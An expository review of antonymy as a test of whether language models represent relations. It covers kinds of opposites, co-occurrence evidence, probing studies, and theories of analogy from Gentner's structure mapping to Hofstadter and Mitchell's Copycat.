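# Antonymy and other relational concepts in language models, and the theories of analogy behind the tests

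## What relational concepts are and why antonymy is used to test for them

A relational concept is a mapping between things, such as a word and its opposite or a cause and its effect, whereas a concept such as *apple* consists of the properties of one thing. Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers often use antonymy, the mapping from a word to its opposite, to test whether a model represents the relation itself or has only stored many familiar pairs. The question comes from psychology, where theorists of analogy have argued since the 1980s about what it takes for a person to grasp a relation.

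In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave models prompts containing five pairs of words, such as *resistant* and *susceptible*, *classify* and *disorganize*, *posterior* and *anterior*, *goofy* and *serious*, and *stationary* and *moving*. These are followed by a sixth word, *hairy*, and a blank. The prompt has no instruction and doesn't include the word "opposite". Most readers see the rule after a pair or two and fill in *bald*, *hairless*, or perhaps *smooth*. The model also has to infer the rule from the examples. Current models do this easily, so the score is less interesting than what inside the model produces the answer.

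Some vocabulary from the study of analogy helps here. An object is anything one can name, such as a planet, an electron or a word. An attribute is a property that an object has by itself, like being round or being large. A relation holds between two or more objects: a planet orbits the sun, and *hot* is the opposite of *cold*. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, illustrate the difference with the old comparison between the solar system and the atom. A planet and an electron have very few attributes in common, but each orbits something, and the comparison rests on that relation. (Dedre Gentner's structure mapping theory makes this distinction the basis of a general account of analogy.)

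A four-term analogy says that A is related to B as C is to D, written A:B::C:D. Leaving out the last term makes it a problem. For example, the answer to planet:sun::electron:? is *nucleus*. The prompt about *hairy* is a problem of this form with five example pairs instead of one. The extra pairs help because a single pair fits several relations. *Hot* and *cold* are opposites, but they are also temperature words, short adjectives and words that often occur together. Few rules other than "opposite" fit all five pairs.

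### Kinds of opposites

Linguists divide opposites into several kinds. Gradable antonyms, such as *hot* and *cold* or *tall* and *short*, lie towards the two ends of a scale with a middle ground between them, so soup that is not hot need not be cold. Complementary antonyms have no middle ground. A number that is not even is odd, and an animal that is not dead is alive. Converses, such as *parent* and *child* or *buy* and *sell*, describe one relationship from two sides, so if Ann is Ben's parent, Ben is Ann's child. Some linguists use "antonym" only for the gradable kind, while others use it for all of these and for pairs of actions that undo each other, such as *dress* and *undress*.

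Tests of language models use the broad sense of antonymy, mostly without comment. In the prompt above, *goofy* and *serious* are gradable, *stationary* and *moving* are complementary, and *posterior* and *anterior* behave like converses, since one thing is posterior to another exactly when the other is anterior to it. A model that completes the prompt therefore has to treat these pairs as examples of one relation, where a semanticist would distinguish three or four.

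In all these kinds, the two words conflict but are otherwise very similar. *Big* and *small* can't both describe the same stone at the same time, but both are adjectives that apply to physical things and concern size. Conflict alone is not enough, since people don't call *square* the opposite of *triangular*, even though no figure is both.

This also explains why many words have no opposite. To have one, a word needs a dimension with another word on the far side, and *table* has no such dimension. *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy* (Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga, 2025) found only 97 usable pairs of antonymous nouns in WordNet, a dictionary database that links English words by their relations, compared with 11,664 pairs in which one noun names a broader category than the other. Adjectives supplied 192 antonym pairs, the most of any word class.

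Some words have several opposites, either because they have several senses or because one sense involves more than one dimension. The opposite of *tall* is *short* for a person but *low* for a building. The opposite of *white* is usually *black*, but for wine it is *red*. *Simple* contrasts with both *difficult* and *complex*.

*Hot* pairs with *cold* but not with *chill*, although *chill* is close to *cold* in meaning. For this reason, many linguists regard antonymy as partly a relation between particular word forms. The WordNet sample supports this view. The more frequent word of an antonym pair had one partner on average, while the averages for the other relations that Cao and colleagues counted ranged from 1.7 to 6.7.

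### Opposites in text

Language models learn from text, where opposites occur in much the same surroundings. Most computer methods for word meaning go back to the linguist Zellig Harris, who proposed in 1954 that differences in meaning correspond to differences in the surroundings in which words occur. These methods give each word a vector, a long list of numbers, and place words with similar surroundings close together. This works well for finding related words but badly for telling opposites from synonyms, because where one member of a pair of opposites fits into a sentence, the other nearly always fits too. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) calls this the distributional paradox of antonyms and gives the example of *happy* and *sad*, which both appear near *person*, *feeling* and *day*. *Antonym vs Synonym Distinction using InterlaCed Encoder NETworks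 (ICE-NET)* (2024) notes that in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors from 2014, the nearest neighbours of *small* are a mixture of synonyms, antonyms and irrelevant words.

However, opposites occur together in a sentence far more often than chance would predict. Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga measured this in 17.7 million sentences of contemporary American English. For each pair of words, they counted the sentences with both words, with only one of them, and with neither, and compared each count O with the count E expected if the words occurred independently. Their score is G² = 2 Σ O log(O/E), summed over these cases, and a higher score means a stronger association. Antonymous adjectives averaged 2,309, synonymous adjectives 120 and unrelated adjectives 9. Antonymous nouns averaged 11,144, though two extreme pairs (*child* and *parent*, *man* and *woman*) inflate that figure. Opposites also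 stood closer together than other related words. Over 90 per cent of the pairs that co-occurred significantly had a preferred order, with a slight tendency for the more frequent word to come first.

Certain phrases mark opposites especially clearly. *Distinguishing Antonyms and Synonyms in a Pattern-based Neural Network* (Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu, 2017) reviews earlier work on the patterns "from X to Y" and "either X or Y", which rarely join synonyms. Its program learned such patterns from parsed sentences and used them to distinguish antonyms from synonyms, mostly with better results than earlier programs of this kind.

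A model that learned only which words have similar surroundings would confuse *happy* with *sad*. Learning which words occur side by side would give it a good way to separate them, and modern language models have access to both kinds of evidence. Diera and Scherp tested how well the relation between two words can be identified from the internal states of three such models. They put word pairs into neutral sentences, such as one saying that the first word relates to the second, and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to choose among four relations and "unrelated". In the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the probe's best accuracy was 98 per cent on antonyms and 74 per cent on synonyms. In the other two models, which were much smaller, antonymy was also the easiest relation to identify and synonymy the hardest.

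*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) complicates this. Cao, Yamada and colleagues tested whether the positions of two words in a model's vector space reveal how the words are related. They found that the space reflects asymmetric relations, such as that between a category and its members, better than the symmetric relations of antonymy and synonymy. They read this as possible evidence against the long-held view that word meaning can be learned from distribution alone. The two findings may well be compatible, because Diera and Scherp placed both words in one sentence, where the model could relate them to each other. A relation that a model works out in context need not be reflected in the words' positions in its vector space.

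### Why antonymy makes a good test, and where it fails

Antonymy appeals to researchers because one rule covers thousands of word pairs that have little else in common. For example, *posterior* and *anterior* describe anatomy, while *goofy* and *serious* describe character. If a model uses the same internal state for both pairs, that state is unlikely to be about anatomy or character.

The answer is also usually a single word that doesn't appear in the prompt, so a model can't produce it by copying. Spelling seldom helps either, except in pairs with a prefix, such as *hooked* and *unhooked*, some of which do appear in the tests. Petersen and colleagues point out that many older analogy tests consist of grammatical changes, which a person can make to a word without knowing what it means. Anyone who has seen *try* become *trying* can turn the invented verb *zoop* into *zooping*, but nobody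 can name the opposite of *zoop*.

People also agree on opposites more than on most other relations. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models*, asked 48 people and six language models to fill in the missing nouns in sentences such as "a wall is a part of a ..." and "... is the opposite of a ...". The top human answer was in the reference list 90 per cent of the time for antonyms, and between 54 and 75 per cent of the time for the five other relations. The best model reached 57 per cent on antonyms and typically about 30 per cent on the other relations. The models date from 2018 to 2024, so the ranking matters more here than the scores, and antonymy ranked first for both people and models. The reference lists hold an average of 1.1 antonyms per noun, compared with 3.0 synonyms and 20.5 members of a category.

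Antonymy is also symmetric. If *cold* is the opposite of *hot*, *hot* is the opposite of *cold*, which is not true of most relations in such tests (a fruit is not a kind of apple). This gives researchers a second check on a model's answers. In the same experiment, Cao and colleagues counted how often each word of a pair appeared among the top five answers for the other. People scored 0.88 on antonyms and 0.65 on synonyms, and the best model scored 0.67 and 0.34. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) argue from this symmetry that no fixed offset between word vectors could turn every word into its opposite.

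Antonymy can also be tested in more than one language. Linguists who compare antonyms across languages commonly assume that every language has some strongly opposed pairs for properties such as speed, light, strength and size, an assumption that *Corpus methods for the investigation of antonyms across languages* makes explicit. Opiełka and colleagues could therefore translate their word pairs into French and Spanish and repeat the task, keeping the relation the same while changing nearly all the words.

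Synonymy is a natural control for antonymy because it also links words of the same class with closely related meanings, and the same query can serve both tasks. The correct answer for *big* is *small* after a list of antonym pairs and *large* after a list of synonym pairs. A model that only produced a word associated with *big* would get both right only by luck.

The main weakness of antonymy as a test is that models can easily memorise opposites. Models of all sizes and designs do markedly better on antonymy than on other relations. Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga call this pattern antonymy bias and suspect that it may arise because opposites often appear together in text. Researchers often test models by having them complete sentences, and a model can complete "from hot to" by recalling what usually follows, without any grasp of opposition. A correct answer for *hot* is therefore weak evidence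 that the model understands the relation. Rare words make better tests, and a word that the model has never seen beside its opposite would be better still, though it is hard to be sure that a model has never seen a given pair.

A second weakness is that a query may have several good answers, but the scoring usually accepts only one. A model that answers *bald* for *hairy* is marked wrong if the answer key has *hairless*, even though it has made no mistake about the relation. In Cao and colleagues' human data, the pooled answers of four people to an antonym question contained 4.3 words on average, while the dictionary lists offered little more than one. (Each participant could type up to five words, which encourages looser answers.) Having several good answers also affects symmetry, because someone who gives *difficult* as the opposite of *simple* may well give *easy* as the opposite of *difficult*.

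### The standard dataset

Much of the recent work on language models draws its antonyms from one list, which Nguyen and colleagues compiled from WordNet and Wordnik, an online dictionary, to train their classifier. The list has 15,632 pairs of adjectives, verbs and nouns, half of them antonyms and half synonyms. Todd and colleagues merged the three word classes, removed duplicates and kept only pairs in which each word is a single unit in the model's vocabulary. This left 2,398 antonym pairs and 2,881 synonym pairs. When a word had several listed opposites, as *simple* did, they showed ten examples to GPT-4, a more powerful model than those they were studying, had it choose an answer, and checked its choice by hand. Opiełka and colleagues took their antonyms and synonyms from this source.

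Language models may have memorised the antonym pairs in this list. Nguyen and colleagues needed sentences from which to learn patterns, so they included a pair only if at least five recurring patterns joined its two words in English Wikipedia, which is part of the training data of nearly all language models. The list therefore suits a study of how a model handles opposites it is likely to have seen in training, but it is one of the worst choices for testing whether a model can extend the relation to new material.

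The pairs also vary in quality. In one of Opiełka and colleagues' multiple-choice prompts, the query is *minute* and the options are *conservative*, *hour*, *retail* and *awake*. Only *hour* can be the intended answer, but a minute and an hour are not opposites in any of the senses above. *Spherical* and *flat*, from the same prompt, are also questionable as opposites. In such cases, a model can find the expected answer by choosing the most closely related word, because the other options are drawn at random from the answers to other questions.

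### How a language model processes the prompt

The experiments on antonymy look inside transformers, the type of network used in nearly all current language models. A transformer assigns a vector to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that Todd and colleagues studied closely, has 28 layers, and the largest Llama 2 model has 80.

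Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head at the last token, for example, can bring forward a weighted summary of earlier tokens. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer, or 448 in total, and the largest Llama 2 has 5,120 in total. The multilayer perceptron transforms the vector at each position separately.

Neither component overwrites what is already there. Each adds its output to the running vector for the position, which researchers call the residual stream. For the last token, with h_ℓ for the vector after layer ℓ, m_ℓ for the output of the multilayer perceptron and a_ℓj for the output of head number j,

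h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_ℓj.

After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the most probable token is its prediction. Because the formula adds each head's output as a separate term, a researcher can remove one head's output, replace it with that head's output from another prompt, or add a new vector to the sum, and then see how the prediction changes. Many later experiments depend on this. The dataset requires single-token answers so that one prediction is enough to show whether the model is right.

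In-context learning is a model's ability to infer a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. The prompt lists example pairs followed by a query, (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), x_q, and the model must predict y_q. With the same weights, the model gives an opposite after antonym pairs, a French word after translation pairs, and a plural after singular-plural noun pairs.

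A language model makes different predictions for the query *big* when it follows five antonym pairs than when it follows five synonym pairs. The model's weights and the last word of the prompt are the same in both cases, so somewhere in the residual stream at the end of the prompt there must be a difference that reflects the task. Much of the work on antonymy in language models is a search for that difference. One result is Todd and colleagues' function vectors, which they compute by adding up the outputs of a few influential attention heads.

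### Having the concept and knowing the pairs

A table with 2,398 rows would get every item in the dataset right, but nobody would say it had the concept *opposite*. Linguists debate a similar question about people, which is whether antonyms are a stock of stored word associations or a category that rests on concepts and shifts with context. Kostić, in *On conceptual nature of antonymy*, attributes the first position to structuralist linguistics and WordNet, and defends the second. Murphy, in *Semantic Relations and the Lexicon*, argues that speakers can derive antonymy, synonymy and similar relations from one general principle, and may also store some of the results.

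People can do more than the table does. They can give an opposite for a word they learned this morning, and they give *red* rather than *black* as the opposite of *white* when the subject is wine. Theorists differ over what underlies these abilities, and so over what a system would need, beyond knowing many opposites, to have the concept *opposite*. Gentner emphasizes the alignment of one relational structure with another. Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell, who modelled analogy-making in computer programs, emphasize a readiness to replace one concept with a related one when the situation calls for it. Researchers who work with vectors have looked for a direction in a space of meanings, and those who study the internal workings of models look for a function that the model can apply to any suitable word.

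## The view that analogy aligns relational structure

In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) argued that the quality of an analogy depends on shared relations, not on how many features two things have in common. A battery is like a reservoir because both store potential energy and release it to power something else. The analogy is no stronger because both tend to be cylindrical, and no weaker because they differ in size, colour and substance. Gentner made the same point with a four-term analogy from arithmetic. Although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, 3:6::2:4 is no better than 3:6::200:400, because all that matters is that the second number in each pair is double the first.

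Gentner describes an analogy as carrying knowledge from a base, which a person already understands, to a target, which the analogy explains. She represents both as objects with attributes and relations. An attribute is a predicate with one argument, as in LARGE(x), and a relation is a predicate with two or more, as in COLLIDE(x, y). A first-order relation takes objects as its arguments, while a higher-order relation takes other statements, as in CAUSE(COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)), where x's collision with y makes y strike z. By this definition, OPPOSITE(hot, cold) is a first-order relation. Gentner argued that models representing each concept as a point in a space handle attributes well but can barely express relations, let alone relations between relations.

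The kind of comparison depends on which predicates the two situations share. A distant star system with planets orbiting a yellow, medium-sized star shares both attributes and relations with ours, and Gentner calls this literal similarity. The atom shares the relations but almost none of the attributes, so comparing it to the solar system is an analogy. A sunflower that looks like the sun shares only attributes with it, so the likeness is one of mere appearance. Literal similarity gradually becomes analogy as the situations share fewer attributes. Gentner and Markman (1997), in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, later argued that people use the same alignment process for literal similarity and analogy, with the slogan "similarity is like analogy".

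An analogy does not carry over every relation in the base. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but people who compare the atom to the solar system transfer only the difference in mass. Gentner's explanation is that mass, distance, attraction and orbiting form a connected system in which they constrain one another. If the planet were the heavier body, for example, the sun would revolve around it. Temperature is not part of that system. Gentner called the preference for relations that belong to a connected system "systematicity". She defined it by form alone, so it favours deeply nested structure whatever the predicates mean.

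### The constraints on a mapping

Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017), in *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling*, give the current version of the theory's constraints. Under one-to-one mapping, each item in the base corresponds to at most one item in the target, and vice versa. Under parallel connectivity, if two statements correspond, their arguments must correspond too, role by role. Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate both constraints with two chases, in which Fido chased Fluffy and Fluffy chased Squeaky. If the chases correspond, parallel connectivity pairs Fido with Fluffy and Fluffy with Squeaky. One-to-one mapping then rules out pairing Fluffy with Fluffy, even though Fluffy is the same animal in both chases.

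Under tiered identicality, a relation by default matches only the same relation. Gentner required this in 1983 because, if predicates only had to be similar, the theory would have to explain similarity between predicates, then between their components, and so on without end. But functions that return a quantity, such as PRESSURE and TEMPERATURE, can correspond if this supports a larger match. Different relations can also correspond if both are cases of one slightly more general relation. Gentner and Forbus give the example of "Fido raced around after Fluffy" and "Mary repeatedly texted Fred", which a listener might recode as two cases of pursuing.

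The remaining constraint, systematicity, is a preference. Among mappings that meet the two requirements, one-to-one mapping and parallel connectivity, people favour those that align connected systems of relations, especially systems that include higher-order relations.

### How the Structure-Mapping Engine works

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, turned the theory into a program, usually called SME. Their running example uses water to explain heat. Water flows from a beaker to a vial through a pipe, and heat flows from coffee to an ice cube along a bar. A learner who knows why the water flows, but not why the heat does, might have this knowledge:

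| Water flow (base) | Heat flow (target) |
|---|---|
| GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)) | GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)) |
| GREATER(DIAMETER(beaker), DIAMETER(vial)) | |
| FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe) | FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar) |
| CAUSE(the difference in pressure, the flow) | |
| LIQUID(water), FLAT-TOP(water) | LIQUID(coffee), FLAT-TOP(coffee) |

The program first finds local matches. It pairs each expression in the base with every expression in the target that has the same predicate, then pairs their arguments, without checking whether the pairs are compatible. The one GREATER statement in the target matches both GREATER statements in the base, so temperature could correspond to pressure or to diameter. Matching FLOW pairs water with heat, while matching LIQUID and FLAT-TOP pairs water with coffee. Under the rules for literal similarity, which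 include attributes, the program finds 14 local matches.

It then combines these into the largest clusters that obey one-to-one mapping and parallel connectivity. Water can't correspond to both heat and coffee, so the flow match and the liquid match end up in different clusters. The pressure match and the diameter match can't be combined either, since both use TEMPERATURE. The flow match is compatible with either, but it joins the pressure match because a CAUSE statement in the base connects pressure to flow, and the program merges matches that share a structure in the base before it tries other combinations.

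Next, the program looks for statements in the base that connect to a cluster but are missing from the target. The pressure cluster has one such statement, CAUSE. Substituting the corresponding objects turns it into the claim that the coffee's higher temperature causes heat to flow to the ice cube. Falkenhainer and colleagues call this a candidate inference, because the procedure doesn't guarantee that it is true. The other two clusters produce no candidate inferences.

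Finally, the program scores the mappings. A match between two expressions gets 0.5 units of evidence if they have the same predicate, and every match passes 80 per cent of its evidence down to the matches between its arguments. Objects that take part in a lot of matched structure therefore score highly. The match between beaker and coffee gets 0.93, whereas the match between pipe and bar, which occur only in the flow, gets 0.63. The score of a mapping is the sum over its matches. The pressure mapping gets 5.99, the diameter mapping 3.94, and the mapping of water to coffee 2.44. The pressure and diameter statements themselves add the same amount, so the whole difference of 2.05 comes from the flow of water, which the learner already connects with pressure but not with diameter.

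This first version of SME built every consistent mapping. In the worst case, a flat description with no higher-order relations and the same predicate repeated many times, the number of steps can grow with the factorial of the input size. The later version that Forbus and colleagues describe starts from the best cluster, adds compatible clusters in order of score, and returns at most three mappings. Its running time grows no faster than n² log n for descriptions with n items.

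Some evidence suggests that people also align first and draw inferences later. Gentner and Forbus report an experiment by Wolff and Gentner with metaphors that make sense in only one direction, such as "Some salesmen are bulldozers". People who had to respond within half a second judged the reversed versions just as comprehensible as the normal ones, but they rejected scrambled sentences. Given 1.6 seconds, they strongly preferred the normal direction.

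### What people judge and what they remember

In Gentner's theory, the two situations in a good analogy share higher-order relations. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) used the same set of stories to test both this account of good analogies and whether people are reminded of them. In one story, a hunter with featherless arrows shoots at Karla, an old hawk, and misses. Karla offers him some of her feathers, and in gratitude he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. In an analogous story, with the same plot but different characters, a warlike country fires badly aimed missiles at its neighbour Zerdia, Zerdia offers to sell it computers, and the attacker promises peace. A surface match has similar characters and events but a different plot, in which an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman who later shoots her with a bolt that carries them.

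In their second experiment, 36 students read 20 of these stories mixed with 12 others. A week later they read 20 new stories and wrote down any of the earlier stories that came to mind. Separate groups of 20 people rated pairs of stories from 1 to 5 for either overall similarity or soundness, meaning how well a reader could predict one story from the other.

| What the new story shared with the old one | Soundness | Similarity | Old story recalled |
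|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, events and plot (literal similarity) | 4.41 | 4.50 | 56% |
| Events and plot (analogy) | 4.16 | 4.09 | 12% |
| Characters and events (surface match) | 2.70 | 3.40 | 53% |
| Events only | 2.58 | 2.88 | 9% |

Soundness ratings depended on the plot and recall on the characters, with a correlation of 0.008 between the two across the 80 pairs. All four kinds of pair shared their events, which are first-order relations, but only the pairs that also shared the causal structure linking those events received high ratings. The ratings therefore support more than a general preference for relations. Recall also didn't follow people's own judgements of similarity.

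Plot had a larger effect on memory in the first experiment, where 30 students recalled 44 per cent of the stories after an analogy and 25 per cent after a story that shared only events. Surface matches still did much better, at 78 per cent. In a fourth experiment, people could pick out the relational match when they had to choose between candidates, so Gentner and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is in retrieving the plots, not storing them. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1995) modelled retrieval with a program called MAC/FAC, short for "many are called but few are chosen". It first compares the current situation with everything in memory quickly and crudely, treating each description much like a vector, then runs SME on the few best candidates.

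Critics objected that memorising a list of stories is unlike anything people do in ordinary life, and Gentner (2025) traces the dispute in the overview *Analogy*. Blanchette and Dunbar found that people came up with many more analogies when writing a persuasive argument than when doing a memory task. Trench and Minervino replied that the people writing arguments may have made up their analogies on the spot, so they used popular films that their participants had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When a new scenario resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent of participants retrieved the film and used it in their argument. When only the relations matched, 30 per cent did. Gentner takes this as confirmation that people rarely use an analogy spontaneously without surface likeness. The result does confirm that surface likeness helps a great deal, but 30 per cent is hardly rare, and it is well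 above the 12 per cent in the hawk experiment, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

Gentner notes in her overview that experts are better than novices at retrieving cases by their relations alone, and that surface likeness and relational likeness usually go together in everyday life. In *Reviving inert knowledge*, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) argue that drawing an abstraction from analogous cases makes it easier to recall past events by their relations.

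Children rely more on relational matching as they grow older. Falkenhainer and colleagues cite an experiment with hard mappings in which a systematic base structure helped eight-year-olds but not five-year-olds. Even infants, though, can pick up a relational pattern across examples. According to Gentner's overview, young children struggle because salient objects distract them, and researchers disagree on whether the cause is a lack of relational knowledge or weak inhibition. Language seems to help, since both young children and chimpanzees do better on a difficult relational matching task once they have mastered symbols for *same* and *different*.

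### What a pair of opposites can test

According to the theory, if OPPOSITE is the relation in both pairs, *hot*:*cold*::*big*:*small* should be as good an analogy as *hot*:*cold*::*warm*:*cool*, just as 200:400 served as well as 2:4. In an antonym task, a model that relies on the relation should therefore be able to carry it from temperature to size. People still find mappings easier when the corresponding objects are similar, so doing slightly better when the examples resemble the query doesn't by itself set a model apart from people.

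The task leaves out most of the rest of the theory. In the water example, three mappings competed, and a higher-order relation decided between the two strongest. A word pair has only one relation and no higher-order relation, so there is no system of relations to prefer and no further statement to infer. Even the correspondence between the words is undetermined, because OPPOSITE is symmetric. If a researcher specifies in SME that the order of a predicate's arguments doesn't matter, *hot* can correspond to *small* as well as to *big*. Readers who feel that *hot* goes with *big* are also using the fact that each word names the upper end of its scale.

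People in the hawk experiments failed to recall an analogous case. The model doesn't have to, because the prompt contains the five example pairs. Success with antonyms is therefore evidence that a model can match a relation across unlike objects, but not that it prefers connected systems or retrieves cases by their structure.

Defenders of structure mapping can accept all this. Gentner introduced her theory with a single-relation analogy, so the theory covers such cases. SME must match single relations before it can align a system of them, so a model that couldn't carry *opposite* from one pair to another would fail at that first step. Psychologists worked mainly on four-term analogies until the 1980s, when research on problem solving led them to more complex ones.

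Word tests could also include more structure. *Huge* and *tiny* are opposites, and so are *big* and *small*. *Huge* is also stronger than *big*, and *tiny* is stronger than *small*. The words *boiling*, *freezing*, *hot* and *cold* form the same pattern. The two sets of four words can be matched one to one in 24 ways, but only two of these preserve all the relations. To find one, a model would have to align several relations at once.

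### Where the predicates come from

The most common objection to SME is that it receives its descriptions ready-made. In the water example, someone has already written that the difference in pressure causes the flow, and the right answer then follows almost mechanically. Small changes in notation can also change the outcome. Falkenhainer and colleagues point out that RED(block) and COLOR(block) = RED are logically equivalent, but the program treats them differently because one uses an attribute and the other a function. Gentner's answer in 1983 was that a description should represent how people construe a situation, even if other descriptions are logically possible. That is reasonable, but the theory then makes firm predictions only where there is independent evidence of how people construe things.

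The objection is especially serious for antonymy. If the target description contains only the word *big*, SME has no expression to match with OPPOSITE(hot, cold) and finds no analogy. It succeeds if someone adds OPPOSITE(big, small), but then that person has solved the problem. The choice of labels matters too. If *hot* and *cold* are GRADABLE-OPPOSITES while *parent* and *child* are CONVERSES, the pairs don't match until a more general predicate replaces both. Whether a language model treats these as one relation is exactly what researchers want to find out. (Hofstadter's group pressed the general objection, and Copycat, the program he built with Mitchell, constructs its own descriptions as it works.)

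Gentner and Forbus reply that researchers wrote most of SME's inputs by hand only in its early years, and that other programs have produced most of them for the past two decades. One of these programs, CogSketch, turns drawings into relations such as *above*, *touching* and *inside*. Together, CogSketch and SME score at the 61st percentile on Raven's matrices, a standard test of reasoning with visual patterns. Their reply is a good answer to the suspicion that researchers tailor each description to the analogy they want, but a weaker answer to the question of where concepts come from, because CogSketch's designers still chose which relations it uses.

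Language models are an obvious source of predicates, since they can take in ordinary text. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-Derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with structural mapping in a system called YARN. The language model splits a story into events and gives each one a more abstract description. For example, "Johnny had too many projects" becomes "tasks workload", with the labels "struggle" and "main event". A separate program then pairs the events of two stories one to one and scores the result. YARN chooses the story with the highest score as the analogue.

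Khojasteh and colleagues tested this with two open models of 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. On 360 questions with four possible answers, mapping the raw events with Qwen3 was right 17 per cent of the time, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The abstractions raised this to 46 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the best result from prompting Qwen3 alone. With Llama 3.1, the abstractions reached 45 per cent and prompting reached 28. The abstractions clearly matter, but the results on the second benchmark, which has 1,096 items with two possible answers, were less encouraging. Where the correct story had no surface likeness to the original, YARN reached 47 per cent with Qwen3 and 46 with Llama 3.1, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

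These models are small by the standards of 2026, so the comparison with prompting is weak evidence about the strongest systems. YARN also keeps only part of Gentner's theory. It respects one-to-one mapping, but it compares events by vector similarity instead of requiring identical predicates, and its mapping step has no nested relations. It doesn't test how SME would perform with a full set of predicates from a language model. Gentner and Forbus consider it an open question whether generative models can do analogical processing without being paired with a symbolic system.

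### Higher-order relations or just connected ones

Weitekamp and MacLellan question systematicity in *SMTB*, a September 2026 paper that presents a faster algorithm. They accept one-to-one mapping and parallel connectivity but see no reason to favour higher-order relations as such. They argue that whether a relation counts as higher-order is often a side effect of notation. Many descriptions have no higher-order relations, and for these SME's clusters shrink to single matches, leaving it no good way to choose which match to start from. In a family tree made up only of PARENT statements, the relations form a rich structure because they share people, but SME's scoring does not count this structure.

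SME also requires a cluster to match at every level of nesting. Weitekamp and MacLellan describe a student comparing 4x + 1 = 3² with 4x + 1 = 9. SME matches the left-hand sides but can't match the equations as wholes, because 3² has parts that 9 lacks. It therefore doesn't detect the useful fact that the equations differ only on the right.

Their program, SMTB, pairs one item at a time. At each step it estimates how much matched structure each possible pair could still lead to, and chooses the pair with the highest estimate. The estimate discounts matches that can't hold together in a one-to-one mapping. A cruder estimate, which added up all the matches involving each pair, would start by pairing water with coffee. An optional bonus favours items in large connected systems, whatever the order of the relations.

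Weitekamp and MacLellan compared the two programs on 5,845 pairs of descriptions from earlier research with SME. SMTB was 5 to 15 times faster. Its mappings were about as good as SME's on small problems and slightly worse on geometry puzzles by SME's own scoring, which rewards depth. On problems with more than 128 items, however, they scored about 50 per cent higher than SME's by the same scoring. SMTB found these deeper mappings without looking for depth, they argue, because deep hierarchies also tend to be large connected systems, which it does look for.

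This result is about search, so people may still have the preference that Gentner described. The hawk stories can't settle this, because a shared plot adds both causes and connections, and either could explain the high ratings for soundness. Weitekamp and MacLellan call for experiments that separate the two. If connection is enough, the two sets of four words from *huge* to *cold* would already test for systematicity. If higher-order relations have a special role, a harder test with opposites would need one, such as the rule that metal expands as it gets hot and contracts as it gets cold, which links two oppositions.

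## The view that analogy depends on fluid concepts

The Structure-Mapping Engine needs descriptions of both situations as input. Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell argue that finding those descriptions is the hard part. In their account, people make an analogy by coming to see a situation in the right terms. Those terms depend on the comparison, so concepts have to be flexible. Their computer program Copycat, in development from 1983, implements this idea. Mitchell's book *Analogy-Making as Perception* (1993) and Hofstadter and Mitchell's *The Copycat Project*, a chapter of the 1995 book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, both describe the program in full. Copycat is also one of the few models that use *opposite* as an explicit concept.

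Marshall (1999), in *Metacat*, a thesis that extends Copycat, gives an everyday example of a fluid concept. At a picnic where the paper plates had run out, Marshall happened to be holding a frisbee and suddenly saw it as a plate, without having set out to compare the two. The shortage made the concept of a plate fit an object that normally counts only as a frisbee. Hofstadter and Mitchell call this conceptual slippage, in which one concept gives way to a related one under the pressure of a context.

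### Letter strings as a test bed

Hofstadter invented a small world of letter strings to study slippage in isolation, introduced in a 1984 memo for the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In a typical problem, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to change ijk in the same way. Almost everyone answers ijl, because they see the change as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor". Other descriptions of the change lead just as logically to other answers. "Replace the rightmost letter by d" gives ijd, and "replace every c by d" leaves ijk unchanged. Researchers now give such problems to language models, and Petersen and colleagues point out that a literal rule of this kind is valid even though people prefer the more abstract one.

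A second problem requires slippage. If aabc changes to aabd, what should ijkk change to? The earlier rule gives ijkl, which most people find crude because it splits the two k's. Many answer ijll, letting *letter* slip to *group of letters*. Some people also take the doubled a's into account. They match the aa at the left end of aabc with the kk at the right end of ijkk, which pairs the c with the i. They then read ijkk backwards, as a descending sequence, and replace the i with its predecessor to get hjkk. Here *rightmost* has slipped to *leftmost* and *successor* to *predecessor*.

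The same two slippages applied to ijk would give hjk, which Hofstadter and Mitchell call "downright bizarre". Nothing in ijk suggests reading it backwards. A good model of analogy must therefore make such slippages when, and only when, there is a reason for them.

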